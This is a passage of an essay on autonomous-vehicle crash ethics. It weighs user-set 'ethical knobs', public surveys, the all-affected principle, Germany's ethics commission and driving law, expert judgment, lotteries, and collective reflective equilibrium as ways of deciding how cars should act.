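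The car chooses the action with the smaller expected harm. Suppose the user sets x to 0.6, which gives her life a weight of 0.6 and a stranger's 0.4, so hers counts 1.5 times as much. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing her, and going straight has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. The expected harms are 0.30 for swerving and 0.36 for going straight, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk falls to 70%, the expected harm of going straight drops to 0.28 and the car goes straight, although an impartial car would still swerve. When an action puts several people at risk, the car multiplies the expected harm by the number of people.

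The setting therefore determines how much greater the pedestrian's risk must be before the car will endanger its passenger. At 0.6, it must be more than 1.5 times the passenger's risk. At 0.95, it must be more than 19 times, so the car would kill a pedestrian for certain rather than expose its passenger to a 10% chance of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be lawful, and they leave the limit on selfishness to each legal system.

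It is also unclear whether the plea of necessity would cover a setting chosen in advance. The plea normally requires a present danger, and a user adjusting the knob in her garage faces none. The authors say only that the defence may apply. They expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings, which would at least make users pay for the risk they create. But rich passengers could then afford more protection than poor ones, at greater risk to pedestrians.

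### What people say they would choose

In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) asked people which setting they would buy. They analysed answers from convenience samples of 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan, recruited through online panels.

| Setting people would prefer to buy | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives | 45.7% | 24.6% |
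| Save the pedestrians | 23.4% | 56.9% |
| Save the occupants | 23.4% | 15.6% |

Very few wanted the remaining option, a car that chooses at random. Most people did not pick the selfish setting, but their answers changed when the researchers mentioned family. When asked to imagine a young relative who would often ride in the car, 57% of the UK participants and 40% of the Japanese chose to save the occupants. When the relative would often be a pedestrian, 50% of the UK participants and 74% of the Japanese chose to save pedestrians.

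The researchers also asked people how likely they were to buy a driverless car. Before hearing about any settings, 74% in the UK and 82% in Japan said they were likely to. The UK figure fell to 47% if the law made every car save its occupants, and the Japanese figure fell to 60% if it made every car save pedestrians. Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that letting buyers choose would put the most driverless cars on the road. They argue that this would also save the most lives, since these cars should prevent most accidents.

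However, the survey had no question about how likely people would be to buy a car if everyone could choose a setting. About 77% of the UK participants and 79% of the Japanese participants were likely to buy under at least one of the three mandates. These figures give only some idea of what choice might achieve, because each answer assumed that all cars followed the same rule. A person who would buy a car when every car spares pedestrians may feel differently if her neighbours can set theirs to do the opposite.

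### Good for other people's cars

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, three of the Moral Machine's creators, had found a wider gap between what people approve of and what they would buy. Their paper *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015, published in Science in 2016) reports six online surveys with 1,928 US participants. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and in the second survey it averaged only 23% when the sacrifice would save just one.

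In the third survey, participants imagined riding with somebody else, such as a family member, and rated how likely they were to buy two kinds of car on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that would protect its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. In the fourth, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. They gave a car that kills its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but 33 as a car to buy.

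Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone wants other people to make a sacrifice that they would rather avoid themselves. Governments often solve such problems by compulsion, as when schools require vaccinations. But participants on average opposed compulsion here, and it made them less willing to buy. The median likelihood of purchase was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one that the government required to minimise deaths. The authors warn that, by delaying safer cars, a mandate might therefore cause more deaths than it prevents in the rare dilemmas. They also caution that these were early reactions to a new issue and may not last.

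The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that participants who imagined themselves alone slightly preferred to buy the car that minimises deaths, and that most cars carry only a driver. Takaguchi and colleagues likewise found that purchases roughly followed moral views until the researchers mentioned family. Krügel and Uhl asked a representative German sample about risks rather than certain deaths, and found participants willing to take risks themselves to benefit other road users. People seem to resist putting their families at risk most of all, which is a more sympathetic motive than selfishness, though the danger to pedestrians is the same.

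### Is free choice a prisoner's dilemma?

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that personal settings would leave everyone worse off. According to Bracanović, they think even drivers who begin with a moral setting would notice that selfish drivers were exploiting them, and would eventually switch to a selfish one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by choosing selfishly whatever the others do, yet everyone does worse if they all choose selfishly than if none of them do. Gogoll and Müller want the state to prescribe a single setting that minimises harm to everyone affected.

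Pan (2022) gives a numerical example in *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides on their article. Three people are travelling in two cars, and each person is equally likely to be the one travelling alone. If both cars minimise deaths, one person dies. If both protect their own occupants, the expected number of deaths is 1.5. The second figure follows if only one car's occupants can be saved and each car is equally likely to decide which.

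The example can be extended to cases where people choose differently. Johanna, the driver in the argument, then has these chances of dying in such a crash:

| Johanna's setting | The other car minimises deaths | The other car protects its occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths | 33% | 67% |
| Protect occupants | 17% | 50% |

The 17%, for instance, is the chance that she is alone (one in three) multiplied by the chance that the other car decides (one in two). She is safer in both columns if she protects herself. But if both drivers reason this way, each faces a 50% risk, when each could have faced 33%.

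The arithmetic is correct, but the table counts only Johanna's own survival. Her setting matters only when her car decides and she is alone against two people, and then the selfish setting saves her and kills the other two. She would choose it only if she valued her own life at more than twice a stranger's, which on the continuous knob means a setting above about 0.67. At 0.6, her car would still spare the other two, so a legal limit on the knob could prevent the bad outcome in this example without forcing everyone into the same setting. In other cases a limit would only reduce the damage. As the earlier example showed, a car set to 0.6 may still take a course with a 70% chance of killing a pedestrian over one with a 50% chance of killing its passenger.

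The example also assumes that everyone is equally likely to end up in each seat. When somebody who always drives alone meets a car with two people in it, she dies every time if all cars minimise deaths, but only half the time if all cars protect their occupants. The mandatory setting isn't in her interest in these crashes. Gogoll and Müller derive their rule from a thought experiment about a social contract, which is more convincing if people don't know how they will usually travel, but commuters do know this.

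Finally, the table holds the number of automated cars fixed. If a mandate keeps people in ordinary cars, as both surveys suggest it might, the extra accidents could easily kill more people than the mandate saves. Takaguchi and colleagues mention a possible compromise of allowing personal settings at first and imposing a common one when automated cars have largely replaced ordinary ones. This might work, although by then millions of owners would have to give up a protective setting.

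So the prisoner's dilemma is a good argument against an unlimited knob and a weaker one against a limited knob. It also doesn't cover people who are never in a car. A pedestrian has no setting to switch to selfish when drivers exploit her.

### Everyone the decision affects

The pedestrian's claim rests on what political theorists call the all-affected-interests principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. This principle would explain why neither engineers nor car owners should decide alone. Robert Goodin examined it in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) as an answer to the question of who should get to vote, which any democracy must face before its first vote.

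The trouble is that who a decision affects depends on what is decided. Suppose a town has to choose between a rule that automated cars always brake in their lane and a rule that they may swerve onto the pavement if that will save more lives. People on the pavement are at risk only under the second rule. If only those the decision actually affects may vote, nobody can tell whether people on the pavement have a vote until the town has voted.

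Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any of the options might affect. But someone could always propose another rule that would harm different people, so the principle ultimately gives nearly everyone in the world a say in nearly everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that this expansive reading is the only coherent one, and concludes that the principle then cannot serve its original purpose of drawing boundaries between democratic units.

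There are narrower versions. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether a decision must actually, probably or only possibly affect a person's interests, and whether every interest counts or only especially significant ones. For automated cars, a reasonable threshold might be a probable effect on life or health, which would include everyone who walks, cycles or drives where the cars operate. But somebody has to choose these thresholds, and the affected people can't, because nobody knows who they are until the thresholds are set.

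A rival principle gives a vote to everyone who is subject to a law. However, pedestrians do not obey a goal function as they would a law, yet they can be killed because of it. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties even in the best version of this principle and suggest treating it as one part of the all-affected principle.

### Three choices that come first

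Deciding who votes is one of three problems for anyone who wants a machine to follow people's moral views. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, lists them as standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). He argues that designers must settle all three at the start rather than leave them for the process to work out.

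Suppose engineers decide to ask the public who should have a say in how cars treat pedestrians. They have to choose who receives the questionnaire, which settles standing for this survey. They also have to choose the wording and whether participants answer as drivers, as pedestrians or as neither, which settles measurement. When the answers conflict, they need a way to combine them. A second survey about any of these choices would require the same three choices again.

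The first choices can still be corrected. Baum's example is women's suffrage, which in the United States and elsewhere began with men voting for it. People who have standing can extend it to others, but only under the rules they started with, and those they left out have to wait for them to act. So people can use preferences to revise the answers to Baum's questions, but not to reach the first ones. This matters a good deal for a car maker that runs one survey and then ships the product.

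Leaving the matter to users also answers all three questions. It gives standing to the occupants, measures their views by the position of a knob, and avoids combining them by letting each car follow its own user. Baum illustrates the drawback with a decision much more common than a fatal dilemma. Occupants may want to travel fast, while nearly everyone else would benefit if the car used less energy. He cites a study in which the energy an automated vehicle used per mile varied by 13% depending on its programming. A car that learns its driving style from its occupants gives no one else a say in this. Designers who ignore opinion and program a principle they believe in are also deciding who has standing, because they give it only to themselves.

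### Children, pedestrians and foreigners

Children are the clearest problem for both views. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, as Baum notes, and these people neither buy cars nor vote. He thinks excluding children may do little harm if their parents have standing, because parents care deeply about their children's welfare. The survey of personal settings only partly supports this. Adults who imagined a young relative in the car moved towards saving occupants, and those who imagined one on the pavement moved towards saving pedestrians. Parents may therefore represent their own child in the back seat well, but may give less weight to someone else's child who trips in front of the tunnel. The general public seems to represent children better, since the Moral Machine's participants strongly favoured sparing children without being children themselves. A group without standing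 can still have its interests protected, but it then depends on the goodwill of the people who have standing.

Pedestrians who never ride are a problem mainly for the user view. They bear some of the risk but have no knob to set, and a car's price cannot reflect their objections because they aren't customers. The all-affected principle clearly includes them, and may even give them more than an equal say. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* observes that if the right to participate rests on interests, it is not obvious that everyone's right should be equal. One could argue that pedestrians have more at stake than passengers because they face the danger and get none of the convenience, or that a passenger who spends two hours a day in the car has more at stake. Researchers who count each person's survey answer equally are implicitly rejecting both arguments.

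People from other countries fall into at least two groups. A tourist who crosses the street in front of an automated car runs the same risk as a resident, so a sample of citizens wrongly leaves her out. Someone on another continent will never meet the car, but its energy use may affect him slightly, along with everyone else alive and people not yet born. On Goodin's expansive reading, he has a claim to a say too. It would be strange to give him as much say as the tourist on whether the car may swerve, but quite reasonable to include him in deciding how fast it should drive. So there may be no single group with standing to decide "the car's ethics", and the right people to ask may differ from one part of the goal function to the next.

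### Passengers, pedestrians and observers

These questions would matter less if people gave the same answers whatever their role. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) reports a series of experiments that tested this. In the first, 325 people recruited on a German campus and online saw sketches of a car that had to kill either its one passenger or one, two, five or ten pedestrians. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to answer as the passenger, a pedestrian or an observer.

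Participants in the pedestrian role were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those in the passenger role were the least willing, regardless of the number of pedestrians. All groups became more willing as that number rose. With five or ten pedestrians, the observers' answers no longer differed significantly from the pedestrians', because large majorities of both wanted to save the larger group. Across the series, most participants in every role would give up one life, including their own, to save several others. A further experiment, which used indirect questions, found no sign that people were answering merely to look good.

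So perspective matters most when the numbers are close, which is when designers of a goal function most need guidance. Mayer and colleagues describe an earlier study by Frank and others in which most participants favoured the pedestrian even when they answered as the passenger, which limits the conflict between the two perspectives but doesn't remove it. Chan and colleagues also found highly significant differences between the answers of passengers and those of people outside the car in their survey about camera images.

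In Mayer and colleagues' first experiment, observers' answers differed about twice as much from passengers' answers as from pedestrians' (effect sizes of 0.17 and 0.09), although researchers often treat the observer's answer as neutral. A defender of the observer's view can say that passengers are more biased than pedestrians. A car owner could reply that observers are biased towards pedestrians, because most of them spend more of their lives imagining being hit by a car than imagining being in one that hits a wall. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, but it does show that asking people to answer as observers, as the Dutch campus study did, favours the pedestrians' side.

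The experiment told participants which role to imagine, so it measures how similar people respond when they imagine different roles, not how habitual drivers differ from people who never drive. That difference also matters for the campus study, where only 8% of participants relied mainly on a car. Nearly all the participants were the wrong people to ask if users should choose, but they have a better claim if everyone at risk should, because most of them are usually outside the car. Young children and people in their eighties, who cross the road more slowly, are also at risk, but the study included neither.

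## The view that law, experts or moral argument should decide

Car owners, pedestrians and the public at large all have some claim to be asked. A different view holds that asking people cannot settle how a machine should act, whoever they are. The rule should come instead from the law, from people trained in ethics, or from a moral argument that survives criticism. The case for this view starts with a short argument:

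1. A survey reports what people prefer a machine to do.
2. The fact that people prefer something does not by itself show that it is right.
3. So a machine that follows a survey has not been shown to act rightly.

A machine that follows a survey may act rightly, but anyone who defends it by citing the survey also needs an argument that connects what people prefer with what is right.

### From "is" to "ought"

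Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, consider the premise that machines ought to reflect the preferences and values we observe in people. This premise would make the argument from what people prefer to what machines ought to do valid, but they find it unacceptable because most people cheat a little, and whole societies have practised and condoned slavery. One could restrict the premise to people's good preferences, but identifying those requires a principle that surveys don't provide.

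Their example is a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by observing pedestrians. It behaved well because the pedestrians did. The same method might have produced a "demon wheelchair" on a crowded New York street, so whoever chose which pedestrians it observed had already made the ethical decision. Kim and colleagues make a similar point about the Moral Machine, whose scenarios did not mention race. This omission keeps racial prejudice out of any car built on the results, but it was itself an ethical choice. It also makes the results an incomplete record of what people think, and nobody has tested the remaining preferences by moral reasoning.

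The second premise is disputed. In *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences in the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) point out that public opinion is harder to dismiss if moral relativism is true, meaning that the truth of a moral judgment depends on a group's beliefs, traditions or practices. A relativist could treat a survey of a group as fairly direct evidence of what is right for it. But she would still have to say which group matters and whether a quick click on a website reveals that group's beliefs.

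The philosopher John Harris thinks people's preferences don't show what is right. Paulo and colleagues report that he compares the Moral Machine to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people what they would prefer the answer to be. They reply that majorities can be wrong, but this doesn't show that they usually are, and that moral philosophers can be wrong too. They also cite the political philosopher David Miller, who holds that a theory of justice must be tested partly against everyday beliefs about justice. All this is compatible with the second premise, which is only that preferences do not show what is right *by themselves*. They can still be weighed with other evidence.

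The difference between what people prefer and what is right also matters when engineers use crash dilemmas to test a machine. A test of image recognition works because somebody knows which pictures show cats. Crash dilemmas have no known correct answers of this kind, and philosophers use them largely to show where moral principles conflict. If a machine gives the popular answer in 90% of dilemmas, it predicts opinion well, but that score doesn't measure how ethical it is.

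### Is legitimacy enough?

A defender of surveys can accept all of this and reply that surveys aim at legitimacy rather than moral truth. A rule is legitimate in this sense if people have good reason to accept it as binding even if they think it mistaken. Many people accept election results and tax rates on these terms. Paulo and colleagues quote Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's creators, who sees nothing wrong with trusting well-informed specialists but regrets that citizens had no chance to voice their preferences, especially when the specialists disagreed. Paulo and colleagues add that in a constitutional democracy almost any majority preference may become law if it respects fundamental rights, and they see no good reason to exclude moral preferences.

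But legitimacy is a moral notion too. A survey can give a rule authority only through something like fair treatment or consent, and the answers alone cannot show that the survey was fair or that anybody agreed to be bound by it. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue more generally, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, that combining people's preferences only moves moral commitments, often to places where they are hard to see, such as inside a learned model. Their paper builds on the work of Seth Baum, from whom the three problems of standing, measurement and aggregation came.

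One of their examples shows how much the result can depend on how moral considerations are combined. A platform's software must decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph from an article about chemical weapons. The picture shows a naked child, is in the public domain, and is an important historical document. Removing it does well on nudity, badly on historical importance, and neither well nor badly on public domain status. Keeping it does badly on nudity and well on the other two. If an option needs at least two points in its favour to be permissible, keeping the picture is the only permissible option. If a single point against an option rules it out, neither option is permissible. Both methods use the same assessment of the photograph, so a designer who picks one of them is taking a moral position, even if the choice looks technical.

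This is a good objection to the idea that surveys are morally neutral, but a weaker objection to using them. It can be easier to agree on how to decide a moral question than on the answer. People who will never agree on whether age should matter in a crash may well agree that everybody's answer should count equally. Baum and Slavkovik would still combine preferences, but they want designers to state their assumptions and keep the result open to challenge and revision. The case for counting everyone equally is still a moral argument, though, and it has to be made before the survey.

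### What the German rules forbid

Law has an advantage over moral argument because it can bind people who remain unconvinced. In 2016 the German transport minister appointed 14 people, only one of them a woman, to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. A former constitutional judge chaired the group, whose members included professors of law and philosophy, managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, a Catholic auxiliary bishop and the president of the country's largest motoring club.

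Rule 9 of the 20 rules issued by the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features, such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution, when an accident is unavoidable. Rule 8 states that a decision between one human life and another depends too much on the actual situation to be programmed in a way that is beyond ethical question. In Germany, a human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but not necessarily culpably. A court judges this afterwards, when it knows what the driver faced. The commission doubts that anyone can readily turn such judgments into general instructions in advance.

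These rules were recommendations. Rule 9 entered legislation through the federal government's bill on autonomous driving, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021). The bill requires each vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that gives the highest priority to protecting human life. If the vehicle cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. *Mit Auto-Autos gegen die Klimakrise* (Kirchmair, 2021) dates the resulting Act to July 2021. An ordinance from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr (2022) governs how such vehicles get their operating permits.

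#### Applying the ban to the students' weights

A ban like this would remove the age row from the Dutch students' weights. Suppose a car has two manoeuvres left, each of which would kill one blameless pedestrian, and the pedestrians differ only in that one is over 80 and the other is between 20 and 49. The weights favour sparing the younger person by 1.77 points, and the model predicts that about 85% of participants would do so. Without the age row, the two manoeuvres have equal scores, so the goal function gives no basis for choosing between them.

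Rule 9 would also exclude perceived vulnerability, which students in the earlier rating study ranked third in critical scenarios, because a disability is part of a person's physical or mental constitution. It is less clear whether the rule excludes moral responsibility. Running onto the road is an action, not a personal feature, but the rule also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, and a penalty for harming a blameless person instead of a careless one arguably does that.

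The priority for human life causes a different problem. Suppose the car can either kill a pedestrian while obeying the law or severely injure a similar pedestrian by committing a severe traffic violation, with everything else equal. Under the students' weights, the lawful killing scores −0.70 and the unlawful injury scores 0.45 − 1.87 = −1.42, so the car kills the pedestrian. That seems hard to reconcile with giving human life the highest priority. Deleting the age row would not help, because the problem comes from adding up the weights. The machine would need a fixed ranking in which no traffic violation can outweigh a death.

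#### Where the commission disagreed

The commission found it harder to decide whether the number of people harmed should count than whether age should. It regarded killing one person to save several as wrong without exception, in line with a 2006 judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court against sacrificing innocent people to save others. Yet under rule 9, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

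The commission reconciles these positions by pointing out that nobody knows who the victims will be when engineers write the program. A program that lowers everybody's risk is therefore in everybody's interest, including those it later sacrifices. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. The comparison works only if the program reduces every road user's risk "in equal measure". This condition is demanding because people who usually travel alone, for example, gain less from a rule that favours larger groups. The commission reached no full consensus on cases in which several people are already in imminent danger, and recommends further study.

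#### Does the public disagree with the law?

Participants in the Moral Machine strongly preferred to spare the young, which seems to conflict with the ban on age, but they had to choose one group or the other. Paulo and colleagues describe studies by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray that added a third option, treating both groups equally. With only the original two options, 96.1% of 2,352 people in the United States and Britain wanted cars to save children rather than the elderly. With the third option available, 77.3% chose equal treatment and 22.2% chose the children.

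The wording exaggerated this shift, because equal treatment was the only option that did not mention killing. A second study, with 843 Americans, corrected the wording, and 61.1% still chose equal treatment. The preference for saving more lives was much more stable, at 81.6%.

Awad and colleagues replied that more than half a million Moral Machine participants could adjust their results with sliders, including to a neutral midpoint, and that the preference for the young stayed strong. Paulo and colleagues suspect that people were reluctant to contradict choices they had just made. It is also unclear what participants understood by equal treatment. Even so, these studies suggest that the public may be much closer to rule 9 on age than the Moral Machine implies. That makes the rule easier to defend politically, although on the argument at the start of this section, public agreement doesn't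 make it right.

#### The limits of law

Harris argues that the Moral Machine takes life-and-death questions out of their legal context. He cites an 1884 English case in which two shipwrecked sailors faced a murder charge for killing and eating their cabin boy, although they acted to save their own lives and a third man's. Paulo and colleagues answer that laws change and some laws are immoral. A preference that conflicts with the law may therefore be a reason to change the law.

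Leaving the law unchanged could lead to avoidable deaths. On a conservative reading of German criminal law, sacrificing another person is excusable only if the person whose own life is at stake makes the decision. A programmer is in no danger, so he has no excuse. If two people will both die unless the car sacrifices one of them, he would have to let both die to avoid blame. Somebody has to decide whether that outcome is acceptable, and existing law cannot settle whether it should be changed.

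### What ethicists could teach a machine

One might then consult ethicists. Kim and colleagues describe a method by Susan and Michael Anderson for extracting principles from their judgments. Ethicists look at particular cases and say how far each action satisfies or violates certain duties and which action is preferable. A program then searches for a general principle that fits their answers.

For example, ethicists might agree that a car may cross a solid line to give a cyclist room when the road is clear, but not when a motorcycle is approaching. The program could infer that a car may break a minor traffic rule to protect someone only if this does not endanger anyone else, and apply that principle to cases nobody has discussed. Where ethicists disagree, the program has no agreed answers to learn from, so a cautious designer would automate only the decisions they agree on.

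The Andersons start from W. D. Ross's view that the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are the data of ethics, much as sense-perceptions are the data of natural science. Kim and colleagues object that nobody can check whether ethicists' intuitions match valid principles without first knowing those principles independently, and that anyone who knows them can program them directly without consulting ethicists. This objection is a little too strong, since one might know only some principles, use them to test who judges well, and trust ethicists on harder cases if they have a good record on that test.

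There is little evidence that experts have such a record. People's answers to a dilemma can change with its wording (a framing effect) or with the cases they read before it (an order effect), and neither should matter morally. If training in ethics improves judgment, it should make people more resistant to both effects. Paulo and colleagues quote Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who studied philosophers' judgments. The two wrote in 2015 that if some level of expertise reduces these effects, "we have yet to find empirical evidence of it". Kim and colleagues cite research suggesting that professional ethicists' intuitions do not differ much from those of ordinary people.

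#### Agreement about ordinary driving

Experts might still agree often enough to be useful. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, wrote to nearly 4,000 scholars who had submitted work to a bioethics journal and analysed 457 responses. Each participant judged traffic situations in which nobody's life was at risk, based on either written descriptions or video clips. The researchers varied the driver's character (good or bad), whether the driver obeyed the rules, and whether there was a collision. They also measured how strongly participants favoured virtue ethics, duty-based ethics or consequentialism.

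The ethicists tended to reach similar evaluations even though they endorsed different moral theories. Cecchini and colleagues conclude that designers could feasibly base a vehicle's decisions on shared ethical judgments. This is encouraging for cautious designers because nearly all driving is low-stakes.

But consequentialists and virtue ethicists can give similar answers on average while members of both groups disagree among themselves, so convergence between followers of different theories does not establish near-unanimity. Across this study and a second one with lay participants, the most consistent influence on people's judgments was the driver's character, for instance whether he was speeding while drunk or rushing an injured passenger to hospital. A machine has no character in the ordinary sense. The researchers suggest that its goals and driving style can stand in for one, but people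 may not judge these as they judge a human driver's character.

Agreement seems to end when lives are at stake, as it did on the German commission. Its members were not all ethicists, but they heard from several and met in five plenary sessions, and they still could not agree on when the number of people at risk should affect the decision. If ethicists agree mainly on everyday driving, the Andersons' method can teach a car when to give way, but it can't teach the car how to choose whom to hit.

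#### Arguments instead of intuitions

Ethicists can offer arguments as well as intuitions, though. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, the philosopher Patrick Lin describes a car that must hit one of two cyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Someone who looks at this crash alone may choose to hit the cyclist with the helmet, because that cyclist is more likely to survive. But if cars followed that rule, wearing a helmet would make a cyclist a target, and people would have a reason to stop. Most people can see the force of this argument once they hear it, but their answers to a survey that shows one crash at a time probably won't reflect it.

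Lin's argument doesn't depend on his authority, since anyone can check it. The best role for ethicists seems to be finding consequences and inconsistencies that other people overlook, so that those people can judge the arguments for themselves. According to Scientific American, most survey respondents might well agree with the experts if they had time to reflect. That is a reason to let citizens deliberate before anyone counts their answers, rather than to replace them with experts.

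### Leaving the decision to a human

A designer who automates only the cases people agree on needs a plan for the others. Baum and Slavkovik mention three fallbacks for a machine that finds no permissible option: choosing the least objectionable one, asking a human, or deferring action. Photo-moderation software can easily defer by leaving a picture alone until someone has looked at it, but a car moving at 50 km/h can't, because whatever it does while it waits may kill someone.

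One way to defer at an earlier stage is to keep self-driving cars away from places where dilemmas arise. Aimee van Wynsberghe, a technology ethicist, told Scientific American that they should be restricted to dedicated highways. This would remove most of the moral difficulty, but also much of the benefit, because pedestrians and cyclists would still have to rely on human drivers. The German commission holds that introducing automated systems may even be ethically required if they can reduce harm, in which case declining to automate is also a moral choice.

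The German bill leaves some decisions to a human. Under a role called technical supervision, a person can switch off the vehicle's autonomous mode and approve manoeuvres from a distance. For example, if a fallen tree blocks the lane and the car can pass only by crossing a solid line, the car must bring itself to a safe state, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The supervisor then decides whether the car may cross the line.

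This works because the car is stationary, so the supervisor has time to decide. The main objection to leaving crash decisions to a human is that a crash allows no such time. The commission also wants designers to make abrupt handovers to a driver virtually unnecessary, and it leaves control with the vehicle in an emergency if there is no time to hand over. The bill does not require the supervisor to watch the vehicle continuously. The supervisor can decide that the car should cross a line on an empty road, for example, but the car must check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders and refuse it if it would endanger people.

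Even a supervisor with enough time would not resolve the disagreement, because whether a car spared the old or the young would depend on who was on shift. It may also become less clear who the supervisor is. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association, proposes letting companies and other legal persons fill the role, which is currently limited to natural persons. That may be practical for a large fleet, but a company would then have to decide which of its employees' moral views count.

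### Drawing lots

A machine could instead choose at random. This avoids ranking people by age or status and requires no agreement about whose life matters more. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted young and old to be treated equally, and random choice is one interpretation of equal treatment.

Paulo and colleagues object that if a car ignores numbers and picks between two unequal groups at random, it will kill the larger group about half the time. They doubt that people who chose equal treatment would still want it if researchers explained this, since only 0.3% of participants in the first study preferred to save fewer people.

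The size of the loss depends on the lottery. Suppose a car must hit either one person or a group of five. It could toss a coin or use a lottery weighted by the number of people on each side, which would give the five a five-in-six chance of being spared.

| Method | Expected deaths | Chance of survival for someone equally likely to be any of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Always spare the five | 1 | 83% |
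| Weighted lottery | 1.67 | 72% |
| Coin toss | 3 | 50% |

Someone who does not know which of the six people she will be is most likely to survive if the car always spares the larger group. A defender of lotteries can reply that the lone pedestrian does know which one he is, and that always sparing the five gives him no chance. The weighted lottery gives him one chance in six, but raises the average number of deaths from one to one and two-thirds. People also disagree about whether that is morally justified, so a lottery doesn't avoid the need for agreement when the numbers are unequal.

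Drawing lots is much more attractive when the same number of people would die either way. Once the law rules out age as a reason, there is no permitted basis for choosing between the pedestrian over 80 and the younger adult, and a random choice causes no additional deaths on average. But a simpler rule, such as staying in the lane, would also break the tie without additional deaths on average, and it would make the car more predictable. People on the pavement would know that the car would not swerve into them because of a random draw. This also matters under rule 9, which forbids those who create the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who are not involved. A lottery would therefore need a prior rule about who may be entered in it, and a person standing on the pavement has a strong claim to be left out.

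## The view that citizens should deliberate before their answers count

On this view, the public's judgments should count, but only after people have had information, heard reasons and taken time to think. This is a middle position between trusting surveys and trusting experts. Someone who answers crash dilemmas on a website may never have heard the argument about cyclists' helmets, and may not know what a machine would do with her answer.

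Information can affect people's answers even when a question looks simple. In their survey about camera images, Chan and colleagues asked how bad it is for a car's software to mistake a person for road. This seems vastly worse than the opposite mistake, which only makes the car brake for nothing. If these are the only two labels and people rate overlooking a person as nine times as bad as a false alarm, the software labels something a person whenever the estimated chance of that is at least 10%. If they rate it as 999 times as bad, a 0.1% chance is enough, and the car may brake so often that it is hardly usable. A participant who learns this may well choose a lower number without changing her values.

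### Collective reflective equilibrium

John Rawls proposed a method for individuals that philosophers now call reflective equilibrium. A person compares her judgments about particular cases with general principles, and revises whichever seems less credible until the two fit together. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) turns this method into a procedure for making policy.

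This approach starts with the public's judgments, which researchers collect through large surveys and, where feasible, citizens' juries. They then discard answers that change with the wording of a question, the order of the questions or a participant's mood. Participants must understand the issue, have time to reflect, and together represent the whole population. Where possible, researchers also compare what people say with what they do. In surveys, for example, fewer than 45% of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do. Savulescu and colleagues would use such behaviour to correct the survey results, although the behaviour may also reflect pressure or a lack of support.

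Next, a smaller group, which can include policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and lay people, checks how well the public's surviving judgments cohere with ethical theories. Its members do not rely on their own intuitions. A judgment that fits several theories has a strong claim to shape policy, but the group discards any judgment that most reasonable theories reject, however popular it is. The result goes to the ordinary democratic process as a recommendation.

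Unlike Rawls's method, the procedure doesn't revise the theories, because it aims to find a defensible policy rather than to settle moral philosophy. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (Savulescu, 2025) describes the procedure more loosely, with deliberators sometimes modifying the theories and sometimes the intuitions. Savulescu admits that it is not clear how they should decide which to modify. Without a rule for deciding, two groups could start from the same survey and reach different policies that are both coherent.

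### Should a car spare the young?

The public judgment in this case is the strong preference for sparing the young found in the Moral Machine experiment. Savulescu and colleagues conclude that it passes the screening. They accept the skewed sample because it was very large and demographic differences hardly affected the answers. They add that people sometimes treat age as relevant in practice, for instance when allocating organs.

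This seems too generous. A large sample does not correct for self-selection, and most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment once they had that option. If a preference depends on which options the survey offers, the screening should catch it.

Suppose the preference for saving the young passes anyway. Two of the three moral theories would then support it. Utilitarians, who want to maximise well-being, would generally save the young because they have more life ahead of them. Contractualists ask what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. Savulescu imagines a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old who need the same ventilator. Someone who might turn out to be either would want the 20-year-old to have it, because the 20-year-old would gain about 60 years and the 60-year-old about 20. Kantians, like the German commission, object to ranking people by personal features at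 all.

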